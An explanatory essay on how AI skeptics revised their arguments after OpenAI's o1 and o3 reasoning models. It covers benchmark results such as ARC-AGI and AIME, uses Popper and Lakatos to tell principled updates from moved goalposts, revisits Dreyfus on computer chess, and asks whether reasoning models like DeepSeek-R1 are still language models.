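# How deep learning skeptics changed their arguments after OpenAI's o1 and o3

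## What the critics said language models could not do, and what o1 and o3 did

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which large neural networks learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Its best-known products are large language models (LLMs), which first learn to predict the next piece of a text and are then trained further to be useful assistants. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought them to a mass public in late 2022. Skeptics, several of them prominent AI researchers, granted that LLMs wrote fluently but doubted that they could reason through problems unlike those in their training data.

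OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and announced a successor, o3, in December. Both are reasoning models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They scored well on tests of mathematics, science and abstract puzzles where earlier models had done badly. The skeptics had to decide whether their argument had failed or had never applied to systems like these.

Five critics stand out in the dispute that followed. François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and the ARC-AGI puzzles that o3 became known for solving, called o3 a breakthrough and said it worked differently from the LLMs he had criticised. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, called the new systems large reasoning models to distinguish them from LLMs. Yann LeCun, who shared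 the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, maintained that the old limits still applied. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, continued to argue that such systems are too unreliable to trust. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who studies analogy, kept asking whether the models grasp the abstract idea behind a puzzle or reach the answer some other way.

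### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The software might split "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful". The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Autoregressive generation repeats this step, adding each new token to the input. Given "The capital of France is", a model produces "Paris", and then computes what should follow "The capital of France is Paris".

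A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model produces before its final answer. Asked for 17 times 24, a model might first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 4 is 68, and then give 408. The intermediate text helps because every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the model has both 340 and 68 in its input when it adds them.

In the usual first stage of training, a network learns to give a high probability to text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers instead rewards the model for getting the answer right. A model might attempt one equation a hundred times while a program compares each final answer with the known solution, and training then makes the chains of thought that led to correct answers more probable. This method suits mathematics and programming because a program can easily check the results, while no such program exists for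 business plans. In the comments under *o3*, a forum post about the December 2024 announcement, one participant reasoned that the method would work best where a machine can verify the answer, and thought it an open question how far the gains would carry over to softer subjects.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. It can go into a longer chain of thought or into more attempts, as when a model answers an exam question 64 times and submits its most common answer.

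### The shared critique before September 2024

The skeptics' case began with how LLMs learn. A network trained to reproduce an enormous body of text stores an enormous number of patterns. When a question resembles something in that text, the network can recall the relevant patterns and blend them into a plausible answer. Kambhampati, writing in Communications of the ACM in 2023, called this approximate retrieval and warned that people could mistake it for reasoning. A right answer alone does not show which of the two produced it. He compared the problem to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested a candidate's thinking when an interviewer first asked it, but now it mostly tests whether the candidate has studied the question banks.

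If language models succeed by recall, they should fail on problems unlike any in their training text. This was the part of the critique that researchers could test. Kambhampati's group found that GPT-4 solved about 30% of a set of block-stacking problems, and that its score collapsed once they disguised the names of the objects and actions. The disguise doesn't change the logic of the problems, and standard planning software still solves them easily. Chollet instead argued that a trained model cannot learn a new skill from the question it is given, because its parameters stay fixed while it answers.

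Finally, the skeptics argued that larger models would answer more questions because they stored more patterns, but would be no better at questions that were truly new. Each generation of models since GPT-3 in 2020 had been larger than the last and had done better at most things, and optimists expected more data and computing power to fix the remaining failures.

### An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, step by step

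In 2019, Chollet had introduced a test for this gap, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with the breadth of human ability. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, describes it in *ARC-AGI-1* as 800 puzzles that are trivial for people and hard for machines. The nonprofit keeps further sets of puzzles unpublished so that developers cannot train on them, and uses 100 of these puzzles to score commercial models.

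A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. Each pair has an input and an output, and one unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver is then given a final input and has to draw its output. Grids can measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. The solver has two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

One of the smallest examples, from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, uses grids of two cells by two, with numbers standing for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

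- In the first pair, the input has colour 1 in the top left corner and nothing elsewhere. The output has colour 1 in all four cells.
- In the second pair, colour 4 sits in the bottom left corner of the input, and colour 4 fills the output.
- In the third pair, colour 6 sits in the bottom left corner, and colour 6 fills the output.
- The final input has colour 8 in the bottom right corner.

The answer is a grid full of colour 8. A person sees this at once, but it takes some generalisation. Colour 8 appears nowhere in the three pairs, and none of their inputs has a coloured cell in the bottom right corner, so a solver that looks for a matching example finds none. In all three inputs the coloured cell is in the left column, so the rule "take the colour in the left column and spread it over the grid" fits every example but fails on the final input. The solver has to infer that the colour spreads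 over the grid wherever the cell is. Harder puzzles require the same kind of judgement on larger grids, with rules that combine several steps.

LLMs did badly on these puzzles, and making them larger helped very little. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024, scored 5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Simple programs that tried one candidate rule after another had reached up to 50% years before. Further training on millions of artificial puzzles brought a leading LLM to only about 10%, according to the ARC Prize guide. Jack Cole, one of the competitors, reached 34% by giving an LLM extra training on each puzzle's own examples during the test. That result fits Chollet's diagnosis, since the extra training supplied the adaptation that an ordinary LLM lacks while it answers.

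The low scores were weaker evidence for the critique as a whole. An LLM receives the grids as rows of numbers, so some of the failures could come from difficulty with two-dimensional layouts rather than a general inability to reason.

### o1 and o3, from September 2024 to April 2025

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Its launch announcement reported that GPT-4o had solved 13% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad and "the reasoning model" 83% (OpenAI, 2024). The 83% came from o1, which was still in development, not from the preview that customers could use that day. OpenAI's longer technical post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gives separate results for the three models on the exam, the 2024 AIME, which American high schools use to find their strongest mathematics students.

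| Model | Score with one attempt per problem | Score with the most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

OpenAI made these measurements itself and has since retired o1-preview from its API and marked o1 as deprecated, but the scores still help show where the gain came from. Repeating the exam 64 times and taking a vote on the answers added 4 points for GPT-4o and at most 12 for the other models. The rise from 9% to 74% on a single attempt came with the new training and the longer chains of thought it produced.

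OpenAI called o1 "a new large language model trained with reinforcement learning" and reported that its accuracy rose both with more of that training and with more time spent on each answer. The company also claimed that o1 learned to recognise and correct its own mistakes. A year earlier, Kambhampati had seen no basis for crediting LLMs with that ability. Outsiders had little means of checking the claim because OpenAI published only a few samples of the raw chains of thought and otherwise showed users a model-generated summary.

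OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and at first opened it only to safety researchers (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*). One of its charts, which Willison transcribed during the broadcast, put o3 at 96.7% on the same AIME exam (Willison, 2024, *Live blog*). OpenAI also claimed 25.2% on FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best was about 2% (SiliconANGLE, 2024, *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores*). The ARC-AGI-1 scores, 75.7% and then 87.5% with far more computation, were better supported because ARC Prize ran that test itself.

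In its first independent test, the released version of o3 scored well below the 25% OpenAI had claimed on FrontierMath. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, published the result on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reported a score of about 10%, along with OpenAI's explanation that it had tuned the model for speed. The two figures can both be accurate, since they describe different systems.

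The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December, which is now called o3-preview. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) lists the differences, as reported by OpenAI. The released o3 accepted images as well as text, used less test-time compute, and had been further tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training set, but had not trained the released version directly on those puzzles. At the two settings that gave usable results, the released o3 scored 41% and 53% on ARC-AGI-1, well above GPT-4o and well below o3-preview. Later arguments that use the April scores to dismiss o3-preview, or the December scores to praise the released product, confuse the two models.

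On release day OpenAI (2025) claimed that outside experts found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult practical tasks. The company said it had used about ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning and for reasoning at the time of answering, and that performance had kept rising. Both optimists and skeptics could cite this in support of their views on scale. OpenAI had again improved a model by using more computation, as the optimists had predicted, but the computation went into a kind of training and a way of answering that GPT-4 did not have. ARC Prize had already argued in December that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to o3's score. Kambhampati's 2023 claim can be defended in the same way, since he wrote that nothing in the training and use of LLMs suggested principled reasoning, and o1 and o3 changed both.

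OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT. In its December 2024 post, ARC Prize said that ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark that made o3 famous, was already close to saturation when the model arrived. It based this on the fact that a large combination of low-cost entries from the competition site Kaggle could by then score 81% on a hidden set of puzzles.

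## How to tell a principled update from a moved goalpost

Critics can reasonably revise a claim when the evidence changes, as it did with o1 and o3. Accusing a critic of moving the goalposts means claiming that they protected an old conclusion by changing the standard after a machine had met it.

"Reframing" is a neutral term for any change in a critic's claim, the reason given for it, or the systems it covers. A reframing is a principled update if the critic admits what failed and bases the new position on a reason independent of the result. Telling a principled update from a moved goalpost requires checking what the critic wrote and when.

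### Recover the earlier claim

The first step is to find the critic's original claim and its date. The next is to note which systems and tasks the claim covered, whether the critic called something impossible or only said that nobody had done it yet, and whether the critic named a test.

Some claims make the distinction easy. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted the forecast in full in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Simon had specified the system, the task, the deadline and the only exception, so anyone could see in 1967 that he had been wrong.

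Other claims have no deadline but can still be proved wrong. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls that it seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979. IBM's Deep Blue, a champion program that could only play chess, refuted the speculation in 1997.

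Whether a skeptic has moved the goalposts often depends on the scope of the original claim. Kambhampati's 2023 statement was about LLMs, and quoting it as a claim about every future neural network makes it easier to refute than it was.

### Sort the change

Reframings fall into five kinds.

- Conceding. The critic says that the claim was wrong. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, recalled telling his AI students a year earlier that computers would need many years to challenge the best chess players, and admitted that he had been mistaken.
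- Narrowing the scope. The critic keeps the claim but applies it to fewer systems or tasks. "Language models cannot plan" might become "language models cannot make long plans".
- Renaming the system. The critic puts the successful machine in a new category, so that the claim about the old category still stands. Kambhampati's term "large reasoning model" has this effect.
- Changing the measure. The critic stops treating a test as evidence of the ability in question. Hofstadter, quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, granted that Deep Blue played very good chess and asked what that told anyone about how people play.
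- Keeping the conclusion on a new reason. The critic replaces the argument and holds on to what it was meant to prove. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, described his own work since 1965 as a "repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition" that AI built on symbols and rules would fail.

One reply can combine several of these, and you can't tell from any of them whether the critic acted well. A critic can concede a minor point to protect a major one, and renaming can be correct, as it was when zoologists stopped classing whales as fish.

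### Popper on rescuing a theory

Philosophers of science have long studied the difference between improving a theory and merely protecting it. In 1934, Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out something people could observe. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he conceded that a determined defender can save any theory from any result by adding a special assumption, changing the definition of a term, doubting the experimenter, or questioning the competence of the theorist who drew the awkward conclusion.

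Popper's remedy was a set of rules for defending a theory. A new assumption is acceptable only if the theory "prohibits more" with it than without it. A scientist may change a definition, but must then test the altered theory as if it were new. Popper forbade silent changes in how people use a word, and he required anyone who rejects a repeatable experiment to produce a counter-experiment. These rules apply directly to arguments about whether a machine "reasons".

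Popper's example of a bad rescue came from physics. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for a difference in the speed of light caused by the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, and did not find it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink slightly in the direction of motion, by just enough to hide the effect. Popper dismissed this as an assumption with no testable consequences of its own. He later added a footnote acknowledging that the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum had shown this to be a mistake, though he still thought the idea less testable than Einstein's special relativity. So an assumption introduced to save a theory may turn out to be testable, and a reader has to work out its consequences before dismissing it.

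### Lakatos on research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that Popper expected scientists to abandon theories too quickly. Scientists routinely keep a theory that some facts contradict, and often they are right to. Lakatos's radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973) proposed judging whole research programmes over time. A programme has a hard core, which its supporters refuse to abandon, and a protective belt of other assumptions, which they adjust when something goes wrong. The core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, a Newtonian would suspect the atmosphere's effect on light, or propose an unseen planet, before doubting the law of gravitation.

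Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its adjustments help it predict surprising new facts, and degenerating if they only account for facts already known. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after both men had died. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, whose supporters, he said, explained each failed forecast with assumptions "cooked up after the event".

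The argument over LLMs has the same structure. A skeptic's core might be that training on text does not produce general reasoning, and the belt might be claims about particular puzzles and exams. One failed claim does not refute the core, but a long series of failures, each with a new excuse, would count against it. Optimists have a core, perhaps that more computation brings more general ability, and they too may adjust their belt by attributing gains to longer reasoning instead of larger models.

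Lakatos warned against quick verdicts because a research programme can take decades to produce results. He saw nothing dishonest in staying with a degenerating programme and trying to revive it, provided that the record stays public. There is also no agreed definition of a bad rescue. Popper's school called such rescues "ad hoc", but *Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* argues that the school never defined the term in a way that matched how scientists use it. It therefore makes sense to ask several questions and accept that the answers may conflict.

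### Ask five questions

1. Did the critic say openly what had failed?
2. Did the critic argue for the new line before the result?
3. Does the fact that the new line rests on hold?
4. Does the new claim forbid something that people could observe?
5. Would the critic accept the same move from an opponent?

Openness comes first because Popper banned silent changes of usage and Lakatos demanded a public record. Readers can see which part of the argument a critic has dropped if the critic writes "I thought that this was impossible, and I was wrong", but not if the critic starts using "reasoning" in a stricter sense without saying so.

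An argument made before a result cannot have been invented to explain that result away, so it is good evidence of the critic's sincerity. An argument made afterward is weaker evidence but may still be right, since critics can learn something from a new model that they had no reason to consider before. In that case, more depends on whether the new claim is true and testable.

Many reframings rest on a factual claim about a machine, such as how it was built, what its developers trained it on, or how much a run cost. Such claims need checking even when the critic is sincere. For example, a critic might argue that o3 is no longer a language model because it contains a separate search program. That argument fails if o3 has no such program, no matter how early the critic distinguished language models from systems with separate search programs.

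Popper's central concern was which results a claim rules out. "Models of this type will fail if someone changes the names of the blocks" rules out a result that a researcher could check for in an afternoon. "The model does not truly understand" rules out nothing until the critic says what a machine without true understanding would be unable to do. If a reframing leaves the critic with a claim like this, no later result can count against it.

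Popper also advised anyone who has found a fault in a rival's theory to look seriously for the same fault in their own. A skeptic who discounts a high score because the model had practised on similar puzzles should also discount a low score caused by an awkward presentation of the grids. An optimist who calls a skeptic's new criterion an excuse should look at how often optimists have postponed their own forecasts.

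The five answers do not add up to a score. If the supporting fact is false, the reframing fails even if the critic was candid about it. A critic who admits the failure and then makes a risky new prediction has made a principled update, even if the new position is only a week old.

### The AI effect and the case for dropping a test

Optimists often accuse skeptics of the "AI effect", the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. The usual example is chess. After Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, many commentators were tempted to insist that its brute-force search had nothing in common with his thinking, according to MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*. McDermott noticed the same reaction within days of the match. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) describes a similar habit in AI testing, where people treat success on a fixed set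 of tasks as progress toward intelligence but never as proof that machines have achieved it. The paper attributes this habit to the vagueness of the word "intelligence".

If skeptics stop counting each task as a test of intelligence once a machine masters it, no result could disprove their claim that machines are not intelligent.

Abandoning a test after a machine passes it can be reasonable, because a test is usually an easily measured proxy for something hard to measure. People admired good chess because, in humans, it goes along with concentration and planning that are useful elsewhere. Deep Blue played good chess without those broader abilities. Its victory showed that chess was a poor proxy for general intelligence, and it would have been perverse to keep using it as one.

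A critic can call any test a poor proxy after a model passes it, so this reply is hard to tell from an excuse. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions for taking a high benchmark score as a sign of broader ability: the model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the concepts that the benchmark is about. People may also exploit a measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). A critic who wants to drop a test should be able to point to leaked questions, shortcuts, or a machine that passes the test but fails at closely related tasks.

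*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI* (2025) appeared the month after o3's score on ARC-AGI-1. It criticizes that benchmark and proposes another, which would give machines goals in simulated worlds, including a version of Mars, and never test the same approach twice in the same world. The timing invites suspicion, so it matters whether the paper's objections to ARC-AGI-1 predate the score. In the paper's favour, a machine could pass the test it proposes. Benchmark designers can also plan for replacement from the start. ARC Prize does this as a matter of policy, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains, although *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the same people keep substantial control over the revisions.

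### Dreyfus on computer chess

Dreyfus is the best-known skeptic accused of moving the goalposts after a machine succeeded. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he argued that a chess player does two different things. The player first notices that part of the board looks promising or dangerous, perhaps because an opponent's rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves, which Dreyfus called "counting out".

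A computer can work through chess moves one by one, but the number of possible continuations grows too fast for it to examine them all, so it needs heuristics, rules of thumb for discarding unpromising moves. Dreyfus thought the method would fail here, because discarding a move requires judging such things as danger, which depends on the whole position. He argued that a program with a definition of danger fixed in advance would play crudely, while one whose definition had to account for every consequence would get stuck in a loop and never play. The limits of a heuristic chess program, he concluded, would then be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". A table in the paper lists chess and go as "uncomputable games".

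Dreyfus's claim was narrower than its reputation suggests. He was writing about digital computers that choose moves by such rules. He allowed that entirely different machines might one day do better, and that a human player with a computer to do the counting out would be a formidable opponent. He set no date, but he wrote that computers were near the limit of what they could do.

The day after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, Dreyfus appeared on American television with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a long-standing opponent. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) transcribes part of the exchange. Dennett said it was time for the skeptics to start moving the goalposts, and that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus replied that he had called chess a formal game from the beginning and that "of course, computers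 could play, in principle, could play, world-champion chess". His reply narrows the 1965 claim, but Dreyfus presented it as no change.

Dreyfus was right to object to Dennett's version of his claim, which went beyond anything in the 1965 paper. But that paper did predict that a computer choosing moves by rules of thumb would play chess crudely or not at all, and Dreyfus did not openly say that this had failed, though Deep Blue had just beaten the best player in the world. He had been more candid in 1992, when he called his own earlier proposal, that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, vague and implausible.

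Hubert Dreyfus's 1997 argument dated back to 1965, which counts in his favour. He had already separated formal activities, whose rules are explicit, from everyday ones such as understanding speech, where meaning depends on context. Martin and Williams also find that he granted in the same 1965 paper that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, and that chess is such a problem. But he also wrote there that complex formal games would in practice remain difficult for computers, and he left that out in 1997.

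The facts only partly support his reply. Chess is a formal game, but Martin and Williams conclude that his account of what he had always said was true in only one sense. A win by calculation alone would have suited his theory, but Deep Blue searched selectively and scored positions with an evaluation function, which Dreyfus had expected to fail. It also drew on 700,000 grandmaster games, and sometimes, without calculating at all, it followed a line that had often won before. Martin and Williams argue that Dreyfus had not foreseen that a program could use human expertise this way, without anyone turning it into rules.

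Dreyfus's revised claim about chess, that a computer could play at championship level "in principle", is compatible with any result, whereas his 1965 claim could be proved wrong and was. His broader position was easier to test. By 1992 he argued that programs made of facts and rules would not acquire ordinary common sense, and he cited attempts to program an understanding of children's stories that lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. A rule-based program that understood such stories would count against him, though he admitted that nobody had proved one impossible.

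Dreyfus would surely have objected if Simon had made the same move in 1967 and explained that he meant a computer could be champion in principle. In 1965 Dreyfus held Simon to his ten-year deadline, reminding readers that the predicted championship was only two years away. He also compared Simon and his colleague Allen Newell to ancient astronomers who added epicycles to save a failing theory.

Dreyfus moved the goalposts on chess, even though the distinction he relied on was more than thirty years old. His argument about common sense survived because the Deep Blue match did not test it. In a hostile memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), the computer scientist Seymour Papert had already distinguished the claim that some limit exists from the claim that it lies just beyond what machines have achieved. Deep Blue refuted the second claim for chess. Papert also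 complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

### How such judgements go wrong

Claims tend to get stronger as people paraphrase them. Dreyfus reported in 1965 that one program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960. Martin and Williams show that by 1997, journalists were writing that he had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Papert's memo, which has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess", was among the early sources for the cruder version.

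Quoting a forecast without its date can make a correct forecast look false. In 1966 *The New Yorker* summed up Dreyfus's view of a computer winning the chess championship as "computers can't, and won't". He was right if that meant by 1967, Simon's deadline, but wrong if it meant ever. Comments about language models need both a date and a model version, because a remark from 2023 may be about GPT-4, and one about "o3" may be about either o3-preview or the released model.

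It is also a mistake to treat skeptics as a bloc. Dennett mentioned Dreyfus together with Edgar Allan Poe, who had doubted a chess machine in the nineteenth century for his own reasons. Chollet calls o3 a breakthrough and LeCun disagrees, and neither is responsible for the other's earlier predictions.

Finally, people mistake a change of mind for evasion. Hofstadter, who had dismissed Deep Blue, said in a 2023 interview that the speed of recent AI progress had surprised him. Such an admission is a good answer to the question about openness, and jeering at it discourages others from making one. Dennett began the 1997 exchange by gloating, which can't have made it easier for Dreyfus to say he had been wrong about chess.

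## Whether o1 and o3 are still language models

Several critics responded to o1 and o3 by saying that their old objections were about language models and that these systems are something else. Whether they are still language models is partly unresolved, because OpenAI has published little about how it built them. Outsiders can answer more of the question now than in December 2024, because the Chinese company DeepSeek has since released a model about as capable as o1, along with a long description of how it was trained.

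Reinforcement learning does not by itself turn an LLM into something else. The models behind ChatGPT had already been trained with a version of it, using rewards based on people's ratings of answers, and were still called LLMs. A system would be more than an LLM if something other than the network did part of the reasoning, which is why much of the argument has been about whether o1 and o3 "search".

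### Three things called search

Tree search happens while the system is answering. A language model proposes several next steps, a separate evaluator scores them, and a program extends the promising ones and drops the rest until a branch reaches an answer. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo chose its moves in roughly this way. A critic could fairly say that the LLM would be only one part of a reasoning system built like this.

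Repeated sampling also happens when the model answers, but it is much cruder. The model writes many complete answers independently, and a vote or another model picks one. OpenAI did something of this sort at the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest. Its researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad described the entry as an "ensemble of general-purpose reasoning models" that chose which answers to submit (quoted in Willison, 2025). It got 11 of the 12 problems right on the first submission and the hardest one on the ninth. Anyone can also sample GPT-4o repeatedly, so the use of this method is little evidence of what kind of model is underneath.

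During training, the model explores by trial and error, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This exploration ends before any customer asks a question. The finished model writes a single chain of thought from left to right, though it may have learned to give up on a bad start partway through and try another approach. People call this backtracking, but the failed attempt stays in the text, and every later token depends on it.

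Developers can combine these procedures. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search during training, where each branch is a 256-token reasoning step. So even proof that OpenAI used tree search during training would not show that o1 uses it when answering. Only tree search at answering time would make o1 or o3 more than an LLM.

### Early doubts and OpenAI's account

In ARC Prize's post of 20 December 2024, Chollet wrote that "we can only speculate", then suggested that o3 searched through possible chains of thought guided by an evaluator model, perhaps much as DeepMind's game-playing programs search through moves. Later that day Willison quoted the passage on his blog and added that he was not sure o3, or o1, "even qualifies as an LLM any more". Three months earlier, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he had described o1 as a specialised extension of the old trick of telling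 an LLM to think step by step. His December doubt relied on Chollet's guess, so the two opinions are not independent.

OpenAI, however, calls o1 and o3 language models. Its safety report on o1, dated 5 December (OpenAI, 2024), describes the models as "trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain of thought", and its web page for the report refers to "the o1 large language model family". When OpenAI announced o3, its researcher Nat McAleese said the o-series models were still "just" LLMs, trained with the kind of reinforcement learning that had worked for AlphaGo. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports his explanation, including his claim that o3 beat o1 because OpenAI had done more of this training.

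McAleese was in a position to know, and an employee promoting a breakthrough has no obvious reason to call it "just" a familiar kind of model. But his remark was about the models and does not cover any software OpenAI wrapped around o3-preview for its run on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, at first guessed that o1 ran a shallow search as it answered, with a verifier checking each step. He made this guess in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, where he also reported that an OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", and commented that this might not be the whole story. In December 2024, shortly before the o3 announcement, he reversed himself in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, where he tried to show how someone could build o1 without search at answering time.

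The main evidence that o1 used search had been an OpenAI chart in which its accuracy rose steadily with the computation it spent on an answer. The chart suggested that OpenAI could adjust the amount of computation, and changing the number of branches in a search tree would be a natural way to do so. Lambert pointed out that OpenAI could have drawn the same chart without any such control, by asking the model each question many times, grouping the answers by how many tokens they happened to use, and plotting each group's accuracy. He also reported that when his team continued the outcome-based training of its Tülu 3 model well past the useful point, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer, though no search program had inserted them. And he doubted that anyone knew how to make an LLM produce one reliable reasoning step at a time while a program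 branched and checked, since language does not divide into moves the way a board game does.

Lambert argued that o1 could work without tree search, but he could not show that it does. He filled some gaps with guesses, such as that OpenAI used other language models to find where a chain of thought went wrong. His argument was useful because it led to a testable prediction, that plain reinforcement learning on checkable answers should be enough to produce a model like o1. DeepSeek published a test of this prediction about six weeks later.

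### DeepSeek-R1 and s1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek made the first, R1-Zero, by applying only reinforcement learning to an ordinary pretrained LLM, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without showing it worked examples of good reasoning. For each training question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program gave each a reward for a correct result and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places.

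The training rule scores each answer against the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we ignore the reward for layout, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that question.

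Over 10,400 rounds of this, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, the mathematics exam that OpenAI had used to test o1, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Its answers grew longer as it improved, and partway through training it started to use the word "wait" far more often. In one example, the model backtracks within a single chain. Several lines into solving an equation with nested square roots, it writes that it has reached an "aha moment" and starts again from the original equation. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built the second model, R1, with some example conversations and further stages of training. R1 solved about 75% of the 2025 AIME, which was held after its training, compared with 80% for o1.

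DeepSeek had also tried tree search and gave up on it. Its engineers broke answers into parts and used a trained evaluator to guide the search, as AlphaGo does. They found that a text has vastly more possible continuations than a game has moves, that limiting the branches left the model stuck on mediocre answers, and that a good evaluator of half-finished reasoning is very hard to train. They said tree search can help a trained model answer questions, but they could not use it to improve the model itself.

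DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone can check that it is built as an ordinary LLM. Since R1 performs like o1, a model does not need to be more than an LLM to reach that level. OpenAI may still have built its models differently, and o3-preview was a stronger system than o1.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller experiment, *s1*, to test how much training the change requires. They trained an existing LLM with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50%. The researchers then made the model think longer by suppressing the token that ends its reasoning and inserting the word "Wait" whenever it tried to finish. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after the inserted word it recounted and got three. These interruptions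 raised the AIME score to 56.7%, above o1-preview's 44.6%. The gains stopped after about six interruptions, and the model could fall into loops.

The AIME has only 30 problems, so the improvement was from 8 correct answers to 17. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared their method with repeated sampling. They asked the original Qwen model each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it never matched their method. DeepSeek likewise found that voting over 16 samples had almost no effect on GPT-4o's results. It explained that separate attempts cannot build on one another, while a model can correct its own mistakes within a long chain. R1, which already produced long chains, did gain from voting, going from 79.8% to 86.7% on the 2024 AIME.

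*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result to mean that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. A thousand examples are certainly too few to teach a model competition mathematics from scratch. But the worked reasoning in those examples came from Google's reasoning model, Gemini Flash Thinking, so the Qwen model was copying a model that could already do this. Only about 54% of the worked answers were correct, which suggests that it copied a way of working. Another concern is that newer "ordinary" LLMs may have been trained on reasoning models' output during pretraining. DeepSeek guarded against this by using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from August 2024, the month before o1 appeared. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version of the same model.

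### Counting o3-preview's tokens

The best public evidence on o3-preview itself is a table of results from ARC Prize. OpenAI had the model run at two levels of computation, with 6 samples per puzzle and with 1,024. Dividing the total tokens in the table by the number of puzzles and the number of samples per puzzle gives the average length of an attempt.

| Puzzle set | Samples per puzzle | Total tokens | Tokens per sample | Score |
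|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 puzzles) | 6 | 33.5 million | about 55,800 | 75.7% |
| Semi-private (100 puzzles) | 1,024 | 5.7 billion | about 55,700 | 87.5% |
| Public (400 puzzles) | 6 | 111 million | about 46,300 | 82.8% |
| Public (400 puzzles) | 1,024 | 9.5 billion | about 23,200 | 91.5% |

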